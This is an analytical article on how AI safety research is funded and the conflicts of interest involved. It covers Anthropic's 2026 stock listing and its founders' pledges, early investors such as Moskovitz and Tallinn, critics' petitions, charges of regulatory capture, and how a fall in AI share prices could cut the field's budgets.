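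According to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article hostile to the safety movement, Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn has defended his approach, which is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. In the forum discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he argued that well-known founders have no trouble finding money, so Anthropic would probably have gone ahead without him.

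Tallinn accepted that his critics had a point. Even if one investor's refusal changed nothing, a refusal by everyone who shared his worries might have an effect, and on that view he should choose as if he were choosing for all of them. Wei Dai, another member of the forum, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

Moskovitz also served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their shares into a non-profit so they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit. Forbes estimated the holding at $500 million in November 2025 and later said it could be as much as 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 0.8% would have been worth more than $7 billion.

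After the transfer, the couple can't spend the gains on themselves, but a higher share price still gives a charity they chose more money to give away. Outsiders can't check how much this matters without knowing which charity it is or what it funds.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of a conflict of interest because of these ties, in a post that drew nearly five million views. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Coefficient and Good Ventures, which support METR, and that METR then assesses Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the accusation but says the outlet had not verified it. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that the shares had not gone to the foundation. METR refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for testing.

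Bass did not establish that money from Anthropic shares had reached METR. But a donor with several charitable funds can give more from one when another grows, so the exact route of the money matters less than Berger's reply suggests. METR's published work doesn't settle whether it is independent either. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR recently criticised the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, which either an honest evaluator or one reluctant to give offence might conclude.

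### The listing and the promised billions

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The founders' pledge of 80% of their equity was then worth $112 billion. That was about three times the $37.8 billion Transformer had calculated from Anthropic's February valuation, although the founders had not promised anything new.

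Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the same valuation. Together the two pledges come to about 100 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The founders may prefer other causes to AI safety, but even 5% of the total would be five times the field's current yearly funding.

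The money will take time to arrive. In February Anthropic let current and former employees sell shares for the first time, up to a total of $6 billion. On the day of the listing, holders could sell up to 316 million shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $26 billion at the reported price of $83 each. Newly listed companies usually make insiders wait some months before selling the rest. An American donor can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that brings an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for giving the money to a working charity.

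Anthropic's founders will keep control of the company even if they give away shares. They jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. A separate trust, which owns no equity, elects four of the seven directors, but the founders and employees can together overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. A charity that keeps donated Anthropic shares will gain when the price rises, but will therefore have almost no power to make the company more careful.

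### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before the listing, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

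The signatories disagree about much else. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, had also signed. He belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster.

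The Center for AI Safety joined them. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's "safety" branding with what the centre considers a reckless attempt to consolidate power. According to Mint, the centre has also alleged that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

Two of the charges rest on Anthropic's own documents. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. In its prospectus, it also describes using Claude to build better versions of Claude as a competitive advantage. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The allegation that Anthropic's safety work is mainly branding is harder to prove because it is about motives.

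Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision of a "race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful. For this to work, a careful company has to be successful enough for others to copy it. The critics' strongest reply is that commercial success also requires speed, so Anthropic may push its rivals to move faster even while setting them a good example.

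Moskovitz now sounds closer to the critics than to Anthropic. He told The New York Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," and added that Anthropic and every other frontier developer should slow down.

The signatures are also evidence that money from Anthropic's early investors hasn't led everyone who receives it to stay silent. Geoffrey Irving signed, although Coefficient is the only funder of Resolution, the organisation he leads. So did Soares, though Tallinn's fund recommended $1.61 million for his institute in 2025.

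But Irving was criticising a company that his funder's main donor also wants to slow down, so he probably took little risk. Most of the well-known signatories have secure university posts or run their own organisations. The list doesn't show how many junior researchers agreed with them but didn't sign because they hoped to work at Anthropic. A harder test of independence would be for grantees to criticise Coefficient itself.

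### Does Anthropic's leadership pay for the field?

Manifund's figures for 2026 don't support the stronger charge that Anthropic's leadership is roughly the sole funder of AI safety. If it were, almost any safety researcher who criticised the company would be criticising their own funder.

| Where the money comes from | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $1B | 54% |
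| Moskovitz and Tallinn, through SFF and Lightcone Commons | $78M | 4% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 14% |
| All other listed funders | $524M | 28% |

Neither Anthropic nor any of its founders is among the thirteen funders. Anthropic contributes to the Alignment Project, but the whole fund is worth only £27 million. Anthropic staff may also be giving through Longview or other organisations that advise donors or pool their money. Even if staff supplied everything in the last row, they would account for little more than a quarter of the total.

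The charge is closer to the truth if it refers to Anthropic's early investors. Moskovitz and Tallinn account for nearly three-fifths of the expected money. With the OpenAI Foundation included, about 72% comes from donors with past or present stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. These figures are rough because the funders' forecasts are uncertain and Coefficient has some other donors. The distinction between leaders and investors still matters, because an investor with no control over Anthropic can call for it to slow down, as Moskovitz has, but the founders would have to carry out the slowdown.

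The charge could become much more accurate within a few years. If the founders gave 2% of their pledged $112 billion to AI safety each year, that would be about $2.2 billion a year, more than all thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some officials and investors also accuse Anthropic and its donors of exaggerating the danger of AI to obtain rules that suit the company. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. For example, if a law required every developer to pay for $50 million of safety tests, a company with billions in revenue could afford them, but a start-up with $20 million would have to close.

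David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Sacks argued that an existing network of advocates had spread Coxon's warning. *Follow the Power* cites grant records to support his argument. In 2025, Tallinn's fund recommended $516,000 in grants to Encode, whose general counsel was among the first to share the warning. The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

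Wilcox (2026) repeats the charge in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column published after the listing. He points to Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports and its suspicion of open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's. He also objects that Moskovitz helps to fund journalism about AI.

Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that the group didn't use the money to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, the group passed at least $5.5 million from other, undisclosed donors to committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. Because the group campaigns for transparency at AI companies, hiding its own donors makes suspicion worse.

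Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has tried to show that the company's positions don't simply serve its interests. Soon after Sacks's accusation, Amodei (2025) stressed in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* how much he agreed with the vice-president about AI's benefits, and offered to work with anyone serious about the subject. In a later reply to critics, he listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. California's main law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, also puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so those duties don't fall on the start-ups that regulatory capture would be expected to hurt.

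Mowshowitz gives another answer in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. If companies were spreading fear as marketing, he argues, they would not discourage their own staff from discussing extinction risk, and worried employees would not have to resign to speak freely. This supports his view but doesn't prove it, because a company might want people to worry about AI in general without hearing that its own researchers are afraid of its next model.

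The supposed network's behaviour is better evidence against a coordinated campaign. Encode has received money from one of Anthropic's first investors, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked after the company shared it with Congress. Calvin said the bill would override important parts of state AI laws and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

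The same draft supports a narrower charge of regulatory capture. A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still write rules that leave it plenty of freedom. Mowshowitz found parts of the bill stronger than an existing proposal and other parts weaker, and was not sure it would be better than no federal law at all. Even if Anthropic's fears are genuine, legislators have reason not to let it draft the rules alone.

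### Safeguards and their gaps

Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies when a grant would not be suitable. Under a rule it adopted in October 2026, the shares will by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, rather than stay with Coefficient or Good Ventures. According to the charity, Coefficient plans to invest several hundred million dollars in this way by the end of 2027.

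If a security start-up's shares double in value after Congress passes a law that Coefficient's grantees supported, a malaria charity gets the profit. The charity may hope that AI shares rise, but it doesn't decide who gets money for AI policy research. However, the rule applies only "by default", which leaves room for exceptions, and Coefficient's staff may still want a company they chose to succeed. The rule covers companies in which Coefficient and Good Ventures invest, so it may not apply to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved elsewhere.

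The Astralis Foundation refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. But the policy, as Manifund describes it, doesn't exclude outside investors with large holdings in AI companies. Astralis has more than a dozen donors in several countries, and none dominates. Even if it reaches its $100 million target for 2026, it will supply only about 5% of the money in Manifund's table. If the field adopted Astralis's policy today, it would keep most of its current funding but have to turn down most of the money that Anthropic's listing may bring.

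Pooling money from several donors helps a fund survive the loss of one, but it protects independence only if the donors have different interests. Tallinn and Moskovitz are the two funders of SFF's 2026 round and also back Lightcone Commons. A researcher whose criticism of Anthropic offended them both could face the same problem at either fund. The funds' outside evaluators offer some protection, because they may value work that the donors would overlook.

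Public funding is not tied to the share price of AI companies. AI Forge, a joint programme of two American government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, plans awards of about $1.5 million each for university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But governments have their own interests. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August a judge called the administration's action unlawful retaliation, though an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. A university that depends on federal grants might hesitate to publish research that helps either side of such a dispute, so public money is most useful as one source of funding among several.

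Publication rights protect research after a funder has agreed to pay for it. The researchers who study AI's effects on children with OpenAI's money can publish results that OpenAI dislikes. METR, by contrast, had to let OpenAI remove confidential information from its report on the Hugging Face attack. A contract can forbid such edits except to protect real secrets, but it can't help when researchers never propose an awkward study because they expect a refusal.

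Funders could reduce that problem by giving some grants for several years without specifying the topic, and by letting people outside the foundation choose some of the recipients. They could also publish their investments alongside their grants. Readers could then compare what a donor owns with what the donor's grantees conclude, although disclosure wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna could start by naming the charity that holds their Anthropic shares.

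### What happens if AI shares fall by 80%?

Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly depend on how highly investors value those companies.

Such valuations can change quickly. Anthropic's value ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion during its first two days of trading, according to Roberts in *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*. The higher price would have added about $37 billion to the founders' pledge, or 20 years of the field's funding at the 2026 rate. By late November, the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, according to Nolan. These figures may not all count the same shares, and leaving out those promised to staff and investors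 makes the total much lower.

To see what a crash could do, suppose AI safety groups receive $1 billion a year. Donors who hold $14 billion in AI shares give away 5% of that wealth each year, which provides $700 million. Other donors give the remaining $300 million regardless of the stock market. Then AI shares fall by 80%.

| | Before the fall | After, if the donors kept all their shares | After, if they had sold half in advance |
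|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $14B | $2.8B | $1.4B |
| Cash and bonds | $0 | $0 | $7B |
| Their yearly gifts (5%) | $700M | $140M | $420M |
| Gifts from other donors | $300M | $300M | $300M |
| Total for safety groups | $1B | $440M | $720M |

If the donors kept their shares, the field would lose 56% of its income. They could keep giving $700 million a year, but their remaining $2.8 billion would last only four years. Selling half of the shares in advance would halve the loss.

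An 80% fall is severe, but similar falls have happened. Facebook's parent company, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost about three-quarters of its value between September 2021 and November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that same November, along with a charitable fund that had promised large sums for AI safety. Some people had already left their jobs to start projects with the fund's money. Anthropic is very different from FTX because it has a real business, but it has agreed to about $900 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. The Business Times puts this at 13 times Anthropic's annualised revenue.

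The real field is probably less exposed than the one in the example. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion of assets, including shares in hundreds of listed companies. But Austin Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. If their fortunes fall together, having both donors is much less of a safeguard than it seems. Grantmakers should be able to say how much of next year's budget would survive a crash.

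How much a crash in AI shares would matter depends on its cause. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, the danger would also be further away and the field could manage with less money. If they fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, donations would collapse just when governments and companies most needed the research.

A donor could argue that keeping AI shares makes sense because they will be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety research will be most urgent. The shares are a reasonable hedge against rapid progress, but a poor one against a disaster that ruins the industry. Keeping them also ties the donor's wealth to the companies the research is supposed to judge. Selling the shares gradually and holding the proceeds in unrelated investments would reduce both the conflict of interest and the risk to grantees, but would leave a smaller budget if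 AI shares keep rising.
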